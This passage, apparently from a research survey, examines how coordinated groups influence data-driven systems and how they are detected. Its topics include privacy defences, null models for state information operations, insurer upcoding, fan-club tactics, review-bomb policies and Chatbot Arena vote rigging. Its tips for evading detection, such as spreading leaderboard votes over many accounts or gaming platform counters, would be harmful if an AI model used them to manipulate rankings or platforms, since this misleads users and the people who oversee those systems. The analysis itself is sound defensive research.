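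Voting has the same effect. If no nine additions can change an answer, nine genuine corrections can't either. Rare categories are also affected. Suppose 20 pictures of a rare dog breed are split at random among 50 models. On average, about 33 of the models get no pictures of the breed, and most of the other 17 get only one. Even if all 17 recognise the breed, the correct answer wins only if the other votes are split among different answers.

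This also makes the model worse, since many useful features are rare, as Khaddaj and colleagues pointed out. On the traffic sign data, accuracy fell from 89% with 50 models to 56% with 100. The data has 43 kinds of sign, so each model was trained on about 18 photographs of an average sign when there were 50 models, and about 9 when there were 100. A sign with half the average number of photographs would presumably be recognized poorly even with 50 models.

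The evidence on people is less direct. Solanki and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over everyone, but they cite earlier findings that DP-SGD can reduce accuracy for minority groups. This is plausible because a model that fits a group badly gets large gradients from that group's examples, so clipping shortens those gradients most, and a small group has few examples to outweigh the noise.

Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, measured a defence's effect on the worst-served groups, though in a finished model rather than during training. Users made small changes to their images to correct the model's mistakes. The platform defended against this with randomised smoothing, which uses random noise to make a model less sensitive to small changes. The defence weakened the corrections without eliminating them, but it also lowered accuracy for the worst-served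 groups even on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, the users' corrections then barely brought those groups back to the accuracy they had with no defence and no corrections.

### Whether platforms should resist collectives

The first reason to resist collectives is to protect the users who never joined them. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* calls for algorithms "aligned with the majority interests of consumers", and warns that an algorithm that withstands any single manipulator may still be vulnerable to a group. Solanki and colleagues, who are sympathetic to collectives, accept that people can use the same techniques to attack a model or make existing harms worse. Collectives may also want incompatible things, and a platform that yields to the best organised one isn't obviously being fair to the rest.

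*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* presents collective action as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. People whom a model treats badly may have no other way to change it. Solanki and colleagues point out that stronger privacy makes this harder for them, because they have to recruit more members before they can change the model's behavior. Not every campaign harms outsiders. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's simulations, music fans promoted a song with hardly any effect on other listeners.

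Limiting small groups' influence cannot resolve this disagreement, because the limit sorts campaigns by size, not merit. It stops 50 pranksters, but it also stops 50 nurses whose résumés the model keeps misreading, and it may let through a campaign with 5,000 members and a bad cause. DP-SGD and partition voting usually count examples rather than people, so one person with 5,000 fake accounts may also get through. A company that uses such a limit and wants to hear from the nurses needs another way for them to report errors, with a person who can check the complaint and correct the data.

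Members of a collective may themselves want some privacy. Solanki and colleagues use a simple cost model in which a small ε makes a campaign harder to organise, while a large ε makes its members easier to identify. The collective therefore prefers a value in between. They chose the constants arbitrarily, so the model shows only that such a compromise can exist. They add that people may be more willing to join if they believe differential privacy hides their part in the campaign.

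A company could also present a defence against its users as a privacy measure. Solanki and colleagues note that employers can cite privacy law to withhold workplace data from workers' representatives during collective bargaining, but they found no specific evidence that any company uses privacy to defend against algorithmic collective action.

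## Labelled records of real campaigns: how the definition of chance decides the result

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the coordinated data themselves. Social media companies have also published records of campaigns that other people ran. In October 2018, Twitter (now X) opened an archive of posts from accounts it had suspended for taking part in information operations, meaning manipulation campaigns it linked to governments. According to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), the company has shared more than 141 data sets from 21 countries, including every post each account made.

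The archive contains only campaign accounts, so researchers also need control accounts, which are ordinary accounts to compare them with. Seckin, Pote and colleagues collected these for 26 campaigns in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024). They searched for other accounts that used the same hashtags as each campaign on the same dates, and saved up to 100 posts from each account. This gave them 303,000 control accounts with over 13 million posts.

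A trainer who knows which contributor sent each example, and when, has the same kind of data. The methods in this section would work on diners' reviews or listeners' playlists, with the same weaknesses. Their accuracy figures would transfer less well. The 503 accounts in the Cuban campaign posted about 9,500 times each, while most job applicants upload one résumé, which leaves very little to compare. The campaigns also aimed to sway readers, not to train a model, and the labels show who belonged to a campaign but not which members acted together.

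### Linking accounts that act alike

Mannocci and colleagues describe the usual method, which has four steps:

1. Select the accounts to study, often the most active ones.
2. Link two accounts if they did the same thing with the same item, such as reposting the same post. Give the link a weight that shows how alike they are.
3. Remove weak links, and usually also links between actions that were far apart in time.
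4. Search what is left for groups with strong links among themselves.

The result is a coordination network, also called a co-action network. It can link accounts that have never interacted, which helps find people who hide their connection.

In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) weight links between accounts by adapting a formula for scientific co-authors. Each item that two accounts share adds 1/(n − 1) to the weight of their link, where n is the number of accounts that used the item. An item used by only two accounts adds 1, while one used by 101 accounts adds 0.01. They reduce this contribution as the time between the two accounts' actions grows.

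Most other methods use a fixed time window, which researchers have set anywhere from one second to a week. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tried windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 labelled campaigns. Window length determined which kinds of coordination they could find, while letting windows overlap made almost no difference to precision or recall. They found tightly synchronised accounts with short windows and slower campaigns as well with long ones, though long windows could also link people who had independently shared the same popular post. If a collective asked its members to change their résumés some time this month, a ten-second window would miss nearly all of the coordinated changes.

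The cut-off for weak links matters just as much. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, a study of the 2019 UK election, keeps the strongest 1% of links and counts every account they connect as coordinated. This rule would label some accounts as coordinated even if everybody had acted independently, because there is always a strongest 1%.

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They counted an episode of coordination whenever enough agents acted on the same post or comment within a short window. Posts with such episodes received about 500% more early interactions than similar posts without them. Some of that difference was guaranteed, because the definition requires a burst of early activity. A post that many agents happen to like would also count as coordinated. Mukherjee and colleagues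 acknowledge that nobody has verified their labels.

These methods lack a null model, and Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on one. Two studies from October 2026 show how much the results depend on which null model is used.

### Shuffling who used what

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, ask whether two accounts have more in common than their activity and the popularity of the items would explain. Their method has six steps:

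1. Count how often each account used each item, separately for reposted posts, hashtags and web links. Leave out rarely used items and accounts with little activity.
2. Multiply each count by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Rare items then count for more.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts, which is 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.
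4. List every use of an item in a table with two columns, account and item. Keep the account column fixed and shuffle the item column. Each account is now as active as before and each item as popular, but who used what is random.
5. Compare the real similarity with 100,000 random ones. If β of them are at least as high, the p-value is (1 + β)/(1 + 100,000).
6. Combine a pair's p-values for the three kinds of item, then combine the results for all of an account's partners into one score.

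Fully shuffling the table that many times would take too long, so the researchers instead draw items at random in proportion to their popularity.

Two pairs of accounts from the Cuban data show why this is useful. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so any method with a fixed similarity threshold would flag both or neither. For the less active pair, the p-value was below 0.01, so chance would rarely make them so alike. For the more active pair, it was above 0.9, so random hashtags would usually have made them even more alike. When two accounts each use ten hashtags at random, their median similarity is about 0.2. With 500 each, it is above 0.9, because both accounts end up using the popular hashtags in about the same proportions.

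Silva and colleagues conclude that the first pair is likely coordinated and the second is not. The second conclusion is too strong, because a high p-value means only that the hashtags give no evidence of coordination. Two very busy members of the same campaign could easily have a high p-value.

The null model also ignores people's interests. In a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, although chance should produce about 1%. This is probably because people stick to their own topics, so most pairs have less in common than they would in the shuffled data. If so, two honest fans of the same football club would have much more in common than chance would produce. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that shared interests can explain some of the overlap they measure.

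They tested the method on nine campaigns with about 152,000 accounts, including controls. Most accounts had too little activity to score, which left about 10,000, half of them from campaigns. The researchers tried eight ways of combining the p-values. Multiplying them all together did best on average, with a mean AUC (another name for AUROC) of about 0.75. These are the results for each campaign:

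| Campaign | Campaign accounts scored | Control accounts scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

The method ranked the Venezuelan accounts almost perfectly. It did worse than guessing on the last Iranian campaign, where it rated a control account as more suspicious than a campaign account about two times in three. Six of the eight variants had an AUC below 0.5 on that campaign. A trainer without labels could not tell which of these campaigns their own data resembled.

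Multiplying p-values also means that the score partly measures how many other accounts an account has anything in common with, which depends on how active it is. An account with 100 partners, all with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5, scores about 10⁻³⁰, so it ranks as far more suspicious than an account whose only partner has the lowest possible p-value, about 10⁻⁵. Silva and colleagues say that their combined scores are not calibrated p-values.

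### Four definitions of chance

Silva and colleagues' null model does not use the timing of people's actions. In their study of 26 campaigns, Iannucci and colleagues instead kept what each account did and randomised only the times, comparing four ways of doing so. To see the difference, suppose two accounts share the same link four minutes apart on a Monday morning.

- **Uniform-modality:** Each action could have happened at any time in the period when anyone took that kind of action. If the period is 1,000 days, two independent accounts would be this close about once in 180,000 cases.
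- **Uniform-account:** Each action could have happened at any time while that account was active. If both accounts were active for the same 30 days, the chance is about 1 in 5,400.
- **Account-activity:** The date stays the same, but the hour is random and follows the account's own habits for that day of the week. If both accounts always post between nine and ten on Mondays, the chance is about 13%.
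- **Item-virality:** The time is a random pick from all the times when anybody shared that link. If everyone shared it within ten minutes, spread evenly, the chance is about 64%.

The same four minutes are overwhelming evidence under the first definition and no evidence under the last.

Iannucci and colleagues applied all four of them to seven kinds of action, such as using a hashtag or replying to a post. This gave them 199 layers, most of which cover one campaign and one kind of action. In each layer, they measured the signal, which is the average score of pairs of campaign accounts, and compared it with their theoretical detection limits. A layer is "easy" if the signal is strong enough for a fast test to detect the group. They also tried to identify the group's members using the spectral method, which picks the accounts with the largest weights. Its F1 score combines precision and recall,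 and is 1 if the method finds exactly the right accounts.

| Null model | Easy layers | Mean score of campaign pairs | Median score of control pairs | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 3.43 | 0.055 | 0.36 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 2.57 | 0.021 | 0.40 |
| Account-activity | 54% | 0.73 | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| Item-virality | 36% | 0.37 | −0.002 | 0.18 |

Independent pairs should score 0 on average. The control accounts' average gets closer to 0 as the null model counts more timing patterns as chance, so fewer honest people look suspicious. But the campaign's score also falls, because its members keep regular hours and share links soon after they appear too, and the null model now counts these habits as chance.

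The first two models separate campaign accounts from controls best, but their assumptions about how honest people behave are also the most clearly wrong. Even under the account-activity model, controls score 0.005. That is five times the excess that the sum test cannot distinguish from a coordinated group of 1,000 among 10,000 accounts. Calling a layer "easy" therefore means that detection would be easy if the null model were right.

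The low figure for the item-virality model is partly due to the records including only a sample of ordinary accounts, which leaves many posts and links with just two users. For these, the model can redraw times only from the two users' own actions. If each user acted once, no random draw can be further apart than the real actions, so the p-value is always 1. The model found no signal in half the layers.

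Combining all seven kinds of action made the choice of null model matter less. The four models agreed on whether detection was easy, hard or impossible for 65% of the campaigns, compared with 22% of the layers with a single kind of action, but the methods were worse at identifying the members in the combined data.

The theory did predict where the spectral method would work. The method's median F1 was between 0.39 and 0.48 in easy layers, depending on the null model, and at most 0.04 in hard and impossible ones. For reposts under the uniform-account model it reached 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods on the same campaigns. But the researchers gave the method the number of campaign accounts, which a trainer wouldn't know. They also needed the labels to calculate the signal, so a trainer can't use this approach to check in advance whether detection would be easy.

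### Dense groups that are not the campaign

A trainer who finds a group of unusually similar contributors will want to know whether it could have arisen by chance. A common check is to shuffle the weights of the links between contributors many times and repeat the search after each shuffle. If the search rarely finds an equally dense group, the original group is statistically significant.

Iannucci and colleagues ran this check on groups found by a simple search, which repeatedly removes the account that fits in least. Depending on the null model, the search found a significantly dense group in 181 to 192 of the 199 layers. But the group contained more campaign accounts than expected from a random selection of the same size in only 84 to 143 layers. Under the account-activity model, the signal in 51 layers was too weak to detect, according to the theory. The search still found a significantly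 dense group in 47 of them, but it did better than random selection at finding the campaign in only 15.

The groups in the combined data were mostly control accounts. The spectral method's median precision on this data was between 4% and 22%, and the groups it found had signals 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the campaign's. So some ordinary accounts were more synchronised with each other than the campaign's members were.

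Nobody knows who most of these accounts belong to. They could belong to fans, people reacting to the same news, or other campaigns. In an example from Seckin and colleagues, a campaign account uses the hashtag #crypto, so the controls for that campaign may include a spammer's network of accounts promoting a cryptocurrency. A detector that correctly finds this network will get a worse score, because the labels count the network's accounts as ordinary.

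The shuffling test shows that the strong links cluster more than they would if their positions were random. This is a narrower question than the trainer's, because honest people also share friends, hobbies and time zones, which makes their links cluster too.

### Checking a claim against control accounts

Researchers can measure how alike ordinary accounts are instead of modelling chance with a formula. In one case, this reversed the finding in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) that thirteen states had deliberately coordinated their campaigns with each other. Wang, Li and colleagues had based that finding on how often accounts from one state's campaign interacted with accounts from another's.

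Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, rebuilt such networks and also found seemingly suspicious connections, for example between the campaigns of Qatar and those of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. They then compared them with control accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. For reposts and replies, they gave each account i a suspiciousness score towards a country c:

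score = (S_ic/S_i) × (S_ic/P_c)

Here S_ic is how often the account reposted or replied to posts from that country's group, S_i is how often it reposted or replied to anyone, and P_c is the number of original posts from that group. If an account makes 50 reposts, and 10 are from a group that wrote 1,000 original posts, its score is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002. The score is highest when nearly all of an account's reposts and replies go to one group and that group posts little.

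Pantè and colleagues compared campaign accounts with controls using a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. They also compared five kinds of similarity, such as using the same hashtags or reposting within ten seconds. None of the 197 tests showed a significant difference. For Qatar with Egypt and the Emirates, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. Ordinary people who discussed the same subjects connected the countries about as much as the campaigns did.

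*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* notes that the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns mostly targeted Iran and Qatar, so some of the interactions behind that link may have been attacks rather than cooperation.

The result removes the published evidence that the states acted together, but it does not prove that they acted separately. Control accounts were available for only some campaigns, and Pantè and colleagues warn that choosing controls by hashtag can make the comparison group too broad or too narrow. A trainer could make the same kind of comparison by checking whether 130 applicants who use "{" resemble each other more than other applicants from the same profession, city and month do. Deciding what to match is difficult. Matching on coding school as well would account for the school's template, but it would also hide a protest among the school's graduates.

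### Finding coordination without finding harm

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) searched 4.5 million posts from late 2023 to see which coordinated groups spread misleading claims. They kept only the strongest 0.001% of links and found 11 groups with about 540 accounts. They then checked the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had reposted. Twelve were misleading, and these were concentrated in three groups. One falsely reported that a woman abducted by Hamas had turned up alive in a hospital.

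Most of the other groups were posting advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. In one group, every account posted the same sentence calling for restraint, with a link to a Quaker lobbying organisation's petition. Elmas and colleagues suspect that automated accounts may have helped spread it, but they could not confirm this. Supporters copying a suggested message would also have produced identical text. A platform that treated all coordination as harmful would have removed the petition posts along with the false reports.

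The count of misleading posts may be too low, because a researcher checked only the 12 posts that a language model had marked as misleading, not the ones it might have missed. Still, the researchers found no simple substitute for checking claims. Whether a group's posts were misleading did not correlate with how toxic or emotional they were. Removing the accounts that spread the most misleading posts would have reduced such content effectively, but removing the most active amplifiers in general would not have had the same effect.

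Authenticity is also hard to measure. Mannocci and colleagues found that most studies use a bot score, which estimates how automated an account is. These scores are often wrong, and automation is a poor measure of inauthenticity, since some bots are openly labelled as bots and paid trolls who type their own messages are not automated. Other studies treat synchronisation as a sign of careful planning, but strangers can also post at the same time because they are reacting to the same popular post. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) warn in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* that false positives can silence activists, and that platforms reveal too little about how they enforce their rules.

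### Labels from the company that caught them

All the detection rates for the 26 campaigns depend on which accounts Twitter chose to suspend. The archive contains only campaigns that Twitter caught, and if it caught them because their accounts were conspicuously synchronised, a detector of synchronised accounts will do well on them. Accounts from campaigns that hid better are either missing or, worse, included among the controls.

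Some labels may also be wrong. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) points out that nobody can be certain of the origins and intentions of the accounts in the archive, as Twitter acknowledges. The archive includes each account's entire history, so if a campaign took over someone's account, the posts the original owner wrote years earlier also carry the campaign's label.

Other companies might have labelled the same accounts differently. Mannocci and colleagues describe Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign that appeared on several platforms and targeted the Hong Kong pro-democracy movement. Google and Twitter treated it as an influence or information operation. Reddit judged the posts low-quality and one-sided but did not think they broke its rules.

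Another problem is that a campaign account's record can cover many years, while a control account's usually covers only a few days because of how researchers collected it. Under the uniform-account model, this alone can make campaign accounts look more coordinated. Suppose two accounts share a link four minutes apart. If both were active for the same three years, the chance of a gap this short is about 1 in 197,000. If both records cover only the same two days, it is about 1 in 360. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the simplest null models were best at finding the campaigns. A detector could do well on these data partly by picking out accounts with long records.

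Seckin and colleagues recommend choosing campaign and control accounts that were active over similar periods, which would reduce this bias but leave other gaps in the controls. For the median campaign, the control accounts used only 31% of its hashtags and covered 44% of its dates. They also can't provide a comparison for campaign accounts that used no hashtags.

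## Deployed systems without labels: insurance claims, reviews, fans and votes

Twitter's labels may contain mistakes, but most companies that collect data from outsiders have no labels showing which insurance claims, restaurant reviews or votes were coordinated. Researchers have had to rely on what contributors stand to gain, what organisers tell them, or what a platform chose to discard.

### Insurers that exaggerate illness

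Medicare is the US public health insurance system for people aged 65 and over. Private insurers run some of its plans and report their members' diagnoses to the government, which uses a published model to decide how much to pay for each member. An insurer can earn more by reporting illnesses that its members do not have, an illegal practice called upcoding. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, cite an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. Because audits are expensive and often miss fraud, the researchers looked for a way to choose which insurers to audit.

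The diagnoses are inputs to a payment model, not training data. But anyone who trained a model on them would also have to work out whether an insurer that reports a lot of diabetes has ill members or is exaggerating.

Chang and colleagues assume that each insurer, p, reports the diagnosis rate d that maximises

R(d) − λₚ × c(d − d*ₚ)

The terms are:

- R(d) is the payment for reporting the rate d.
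- d*ₚ is the true rate among the insurer's members.
- c is the cost of departing from the truth, such as producing false evidence or risking a penalty.
- λₚ is the "gaming deterrence parameter", which measures how much that cost matters to the insurer. The lower it is, the more the insurer exaggerates.

All insurers share the same R and c. The payment rises with the reported rate at a constant or slowing pace, while the cost rises at an ever faster pace. Each insurer therefore has one best rate to report, which is never below its true rate.

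Suppose R(d) is simply d and c is the square of the exaggeration. The best choice is then to report d* + 1/(2λ). Chang and colleagues give an example with two insurers:

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True λ | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| Exaggeration | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ that fits the reported rate | 5 | 3.66 |

The government sees only the reported rate. If every reported diagnosis were false, the true rate would be 0 and λ would be R′(d)/c′(d), the ratio of the two slopes, which is 1/(2d) here. If every diagnosis were genuine, λ would be infinite. Any value in between also fits, so the data give only a lower bound on λ. Similarly, the proof for pooled data showed that any share from zero up to a ceiling could explain the same mixture.

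The bounds also rank the two insurers in the wrong order. An auditor who started with the lowest bound would investigate Insurer 2, which has sicker members, before Insurer 1, which exaggerates three times as much.

### Comparing insurers on similar patients

Chang and colleagues prove that insurers can be ranked by λ even though the values of λ can't be recovered. If two insurers had members with the same true diagnosis rate, the one with the lower λ would report more diagnoses. With Insurer 2's members, Insurer 1 would report 17% instead of 13.7%.

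Nobody can swap the members, so the method estimates what would happen:

1. Train a model to predict a patient's reported diagnosis from the patient's characteristics and insurer.
2. For a pair of insurers, predict each patient's diagnosis twice, once under each insurer.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions. The insurer with the higher predictions is the one more willing to exaggerate.
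4. Do this for every pair and sort the insurers by the results.

This also requires that the recorded characteristics be truthful and account for every difference between the insurers' members that affects their diagnoses. Every kind of patient must have some chance of being with each insurer, or there will be nobody to compare.

Most importantly, the method requires that any remaining difference be due to exaggeration. An insurer that tests its members more thoroughly will find more real diabetes, and the method will rank it as exaggerating more. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore differences in the quality of care, and that the data cannot confirm some of their main assumptions.

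Tests of the method used artificial data with 20 insurers and 500 patients each. In one test, the insurers' members differed strongly in health. Auditing the seven insurers that one version of the method ranked worst found, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders. A standard outlier detector found 52%, and choosing seven at random would find 35%.

Ranking insurers by their reported rates could be worse than choosing at random. When membership differed most between insurers, ranking by reported rates scored 0.30 on a summary measure of how quickly the audits found the five worst offenders, compared with 0.47 for random choice. This can happen if the insurers that exaggerate most have the healthiest members. When all insurers had similar members, the version that had found 86% scored 0.61, slightly below the outlier detector's 0.65. The researchers built the data to satisfy the assumptions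 needed for the comparison, so these results do not show how well the method works when those assumptions fail.

The test on real Medicare data is much weaker. Private insurers' claims are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used claims for 37,893 people whose healthcare providers Medicare pays directly. They treated each US state as one insurer, compared patients by demographics and 2018 diagnoses, and then ranked the states by how often providers diagnosed diabetes without complications in 2019.

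Without a true ranking, they compared theirs with 104 statistics about health care in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of how common for-profit providers were, which fits the suspicion that such providers upcode more. The strongest of these five correlations was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036, and the other four had p-values above 0.05. Chance alone would produce about five p-values below 0.05 among 104 statistics.

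The 2018 diagnoses are also a problem, because if a state's doctors were already exaggerating that year, their patients would look sicker than they were, and some of the exaggeration in 2019 would look justified.

Even a perfect ranking would show only which firms are strategic, not whether they coordinated. Two insurers that secretly agreed to exaggerate by the same amount would rank the same as two that made that decision separately. If every insurer bought coding software that added five points to its rate, no comparison between them would change, and the method would miss the practice. Detecting it would require a standard from outside the industry, such as an independent examination of a sample of patients.

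Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to make unfounded accusations, and suggest first running them alongside existing audits without acting on the results. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025), later work under the same grant, addresses the related problem of measuring false reports when some of the change is real.

### What organised fans actually do

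Xiao and colleagues could be sure that the people they studied were coordinating, because organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs let the researchers watch. Two researchers joined the organisers' private discussions and spent one or two hours each weekday liking, reposting and commenting as ordinary fans do.

In the playlist experiment, every simulated member of a collective applied the same rule correctly. Real fans get instructions that depend on their device, country and status:

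- **Device:** To raise a video's play count on the Chinese site Bilibili, fans at a computer can let the video loop, while fans on a phone have to click every 20 minutes. During live streams, Android users could run an app that tapped the screen for them, but iPhone users had to tap by hand.
- **Country:** Organisers believe that YouTube counts only three to five views of a video per day from a logged-in user. International fan groups therefore tell members to log in so that every view counts, while Chinese groups, whose members often watch more than that, tell them to log out.
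- **Status:** Fans on the social network Weibo push comments up by stacking replies beneath them. Organisers think this works only for paying members who interact often with the account concerned. Some fan groups allow only those members to do it, and others ban it altogether.

A single campaign can therefore leave several patterns. A detector that looks for accounts behaving alike might find the looping computers and miss the phones, or treat them as two campaigns. Departures from any one pattern depend on device and country, so they cluster, unlike the independent mistakes in the résumé experiments.

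An analyst can also mistake similar behaviour for coordination between groups. Fan group organisers publish their instructions and borrow from those of rival groups, so competing groups may behave alike without having agreed on anything.

Even the organisers do not know exactly how many people take part. They estimate that about 10% of a club's followers join in simple daily tasks, 3% to 5% in complicated ones, and up to 20% in important events such as an album release. For a club with a million followers, that means 30,000 to 200,000 people, depending on the task. The number of accounts can be higher than the number of people. When Weibo allowed each user one reservation for a new television drama, some fans registered several accounts to make more.

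Some fans evidently had trouble with their instructions, though Xiao and colleagues do not report how often fans misread them. Organisers mostly use pictures to explain the tasks and make videos for fans who cannot follow the pictures. One ordinary fan admitted, "Sometimes, I don't even know what my actions mean." An organiser who asks for a more complicated task should therefore expect fewer participants and more mistakes.

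One of the organisers said that when fans without the right status stack replies, Weibo may mistake them for bots and move their comments to the bottom. If she is right, Weibo has correctly noticed unusual activity, but it comes from fans coordinating, not from automated accounts. But she could not see Weibo's rules, and the comments may have dropped for another reason.

The fans could also be wrong about their own influence. An organiser learned from a Weibo employee that fans should interact with the top post of a topic, so she wrote new instructions. The topic then trended for about two hours, which she took as proof that the instructions worked, but she had no similar topic without a campaign for comparison. Xiao and colleagues had no platform data to check whether she was right. One of the researchers was also an organiser herself, which helped with access but may have influenced their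 interpretation.

A platform can sometimes limit such campaigns without identifying their members. In 2023 the South Korean music service Melon changed its ranking to exclude muted plays, which fans had used to promote singers. The rule also excludes plays by people who muted a song for other reasons, such as to take a phone call.

### How Steam decides that reviews are off-topic

In a "review bomb", many people post reviews in a short time to lower a product's score. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints the policy that Valve, which runs the Steam game store, announced in March 2019. Valve excludes such reviews from a game's score if their topic has little to do with whether future buyers will enjoy the game.

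A tool looks for unusual review activity, without trying to explain it. Employees then read some of the reviews and discussions and decide what the surge is about. If they judge it off-topic, they exclude every review from that period from the score, because reading them all would take too long. The reviews remain visible, and users can choose to see a score that includes them.

When Valve ran the tool on all past reviews, only a few of the unusual periods it found seemed to be off-topic review bombs. A rule that automatically excluded every unusual period would therefore have been wrong most of the time by Valve's standard. Valve acted on 44 review bombs in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020).

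Excluding whole periods also removes reviews by people who were not protesting. If a game normally gets 100 reviews a day and a week-long protest adds 1,400, Valve would exclude all 2,100, a third of which have nothing to do with the protest. Valve accepts this because review bombs are usually brief, so the score should still be accurate without the excluded reviews.

The judgement about the topic is harder to check. After some debate, Valve decided that protests about copy protection and changes to licence terms were off-topic because the typical player doesn't care about these issues, though some players care a lot. Valve's current guide for developers, Steamworks' *User Reviews*, describes reviews about a company's business practices as "valid feedback", and a single off-topic review still counts towards the score. A complaint about copy protection can therefore count if one player makes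 it but may not if thousands make it in the same week.

Valve's definition of a review bomb doesn't require reviewers to have agreed to act together. If 5,000 players independently get angry about the same licence change, Valve can exclude their reviews as if they were an organised group. If an update breaks the game, Valve's guide advises developers to fix it and wait for the anger to pass, so reviews from a coordinated protest about a real fault could still count towards the score. The policy separates relevant complaints from irrelevant ones, which may be what a shop needs, but Valve's decisions don't show whether the reviewers coordinated.

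### How Yelp judges protest reviews

The review site Yelp instead requires a review to describe a genuine, firsthand experience as a customer. In a summary of its 2025 safety report, Yelp says it looks for unusual spikes when a business attracts public attention. Its employees may then temporarily block new posts and put a warning on the page.

Yelp placed more than 1,190 warnings in 2025 for surges of reviews that did not reflect firsthand experience. It placed another 266 on businesses accused of discrimination or reported to be targets of it. It removed over 80,000 reviews in connection with these warnings. In 2024, it placed 920 such warnings and removed over 56,900 reviews. The increase could reflect more protests, more media attention or stricter enforcement. The figures also don't show how many of the removed reviews came from actual customers.

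Rutgers' *Not All “Review Bombing” Is Bad for Business* describes a 2024 study in which the geographer Will Payne looked at reviews that Yelp had removed. He collected tens of thousands of reviews of US businesses involved in political controversies between 2004 and 2021 and examined two restaurants closely.

Comet Ping Pong in Washington, D.C., was the subject of a false conspiracy theory in 2016. Most of its hostile reviewers gave locations on the West Coast. Yelp removed 283 reviews, of which 229 gave one star. Pi Pizzeria in St. Louis attracted attention in 2017 after its owner publicly supported the Black Lives Matter movement. The reviewers who responded were mostly local and split about evenly between supporters and opponents. Yelp removed 588 reviews, which were mostly favourable and had an average rating close to the restaurant's usual four stars.

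Payne considers many of the Pi Pizzeria removals mistakes, because local people were thanking a business for supporting their neighbourhood. Under Yelp's rule, however, it is correct to remove a review that only thanks the owner for his politics, because it doesn't describe a customer's visit. The false positive rate therefore depends on whose definition of a mistake is used, even when everyone agrees on what a review says.

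Location helps distinguish these two cases, but users report their own locations and may have moved since. Living in St. Louis also doesn't prove that someone has eaten at the restaurant. Distant users aren't necessarily coordinating either, since thousands of strangers can read the same conspiracy theory and react separately.

Yelp also looks for evidence that reviewers are coordinating. It monitors and infiltrates groups that trade reviews, and in 2025 it placed 363 warnings on businesses with suspicious positive reviews. It issues these warnings when many reviews come from one internet address, or from users who may belong to a group that buys and sells reviews. Finding a group's offer to pay for reviews is much stronger evidence than similar wording or timing. A shared address is weaker evidence, because customers who review a café over its wifi also share one.

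Other platforms reveal less about how they decide. In *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, Google promises to remove fake content and pause new reviews when spam reviews spike. The Tech Policy Press commentary *what review bombing tells us about the future of dissent* criticises Google and Amazon for giving no clear criteria for deleting reviews or removing users. It also describes a simpler rule at Metacritic, which accepts no user reviews of a new video game for the first 36 hours. Metacritic can apply this rule without judging anyone's motives, but it also delays reviews from honest early players.

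### Detecting rigged votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. These votes are the training data for a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other.

Two studies proposed ways to detect people who vote for a favoured model regardless of its answers, and both tested their methods by adding simulated attackers to past votes. The first, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025), includes a note from Chatbot Arena that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

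Their test compares a user's votes with a null model of how honest users vote. It multiplies the probabilities of the user's votes under that model to get a likelihood, L, and calculates

T = −2 ln(L)

Improbable votes give a high T. The platform then simulates many honest users and calculates what fraction of them have a T at least as high as the user's. If this p-value is below 0.01, the platform flags the user.

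Suppose honest users prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and someone repeatedly votes for B. After three votes the p-value is 0.3³, or 0.027, which is too high to flag. After four it is 0.0081, and the test flags the user. An attacker could avoid this by casting only three votes from each of many accounts. The test would also flag an honest user who votes for B four times because it is better at her kind of work, since the null model assumes that honest users have similar preferences.

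Even if the null model is right, the test flags about 1% of honest users, so if attackers are rare, most of the flagged users will be honest.

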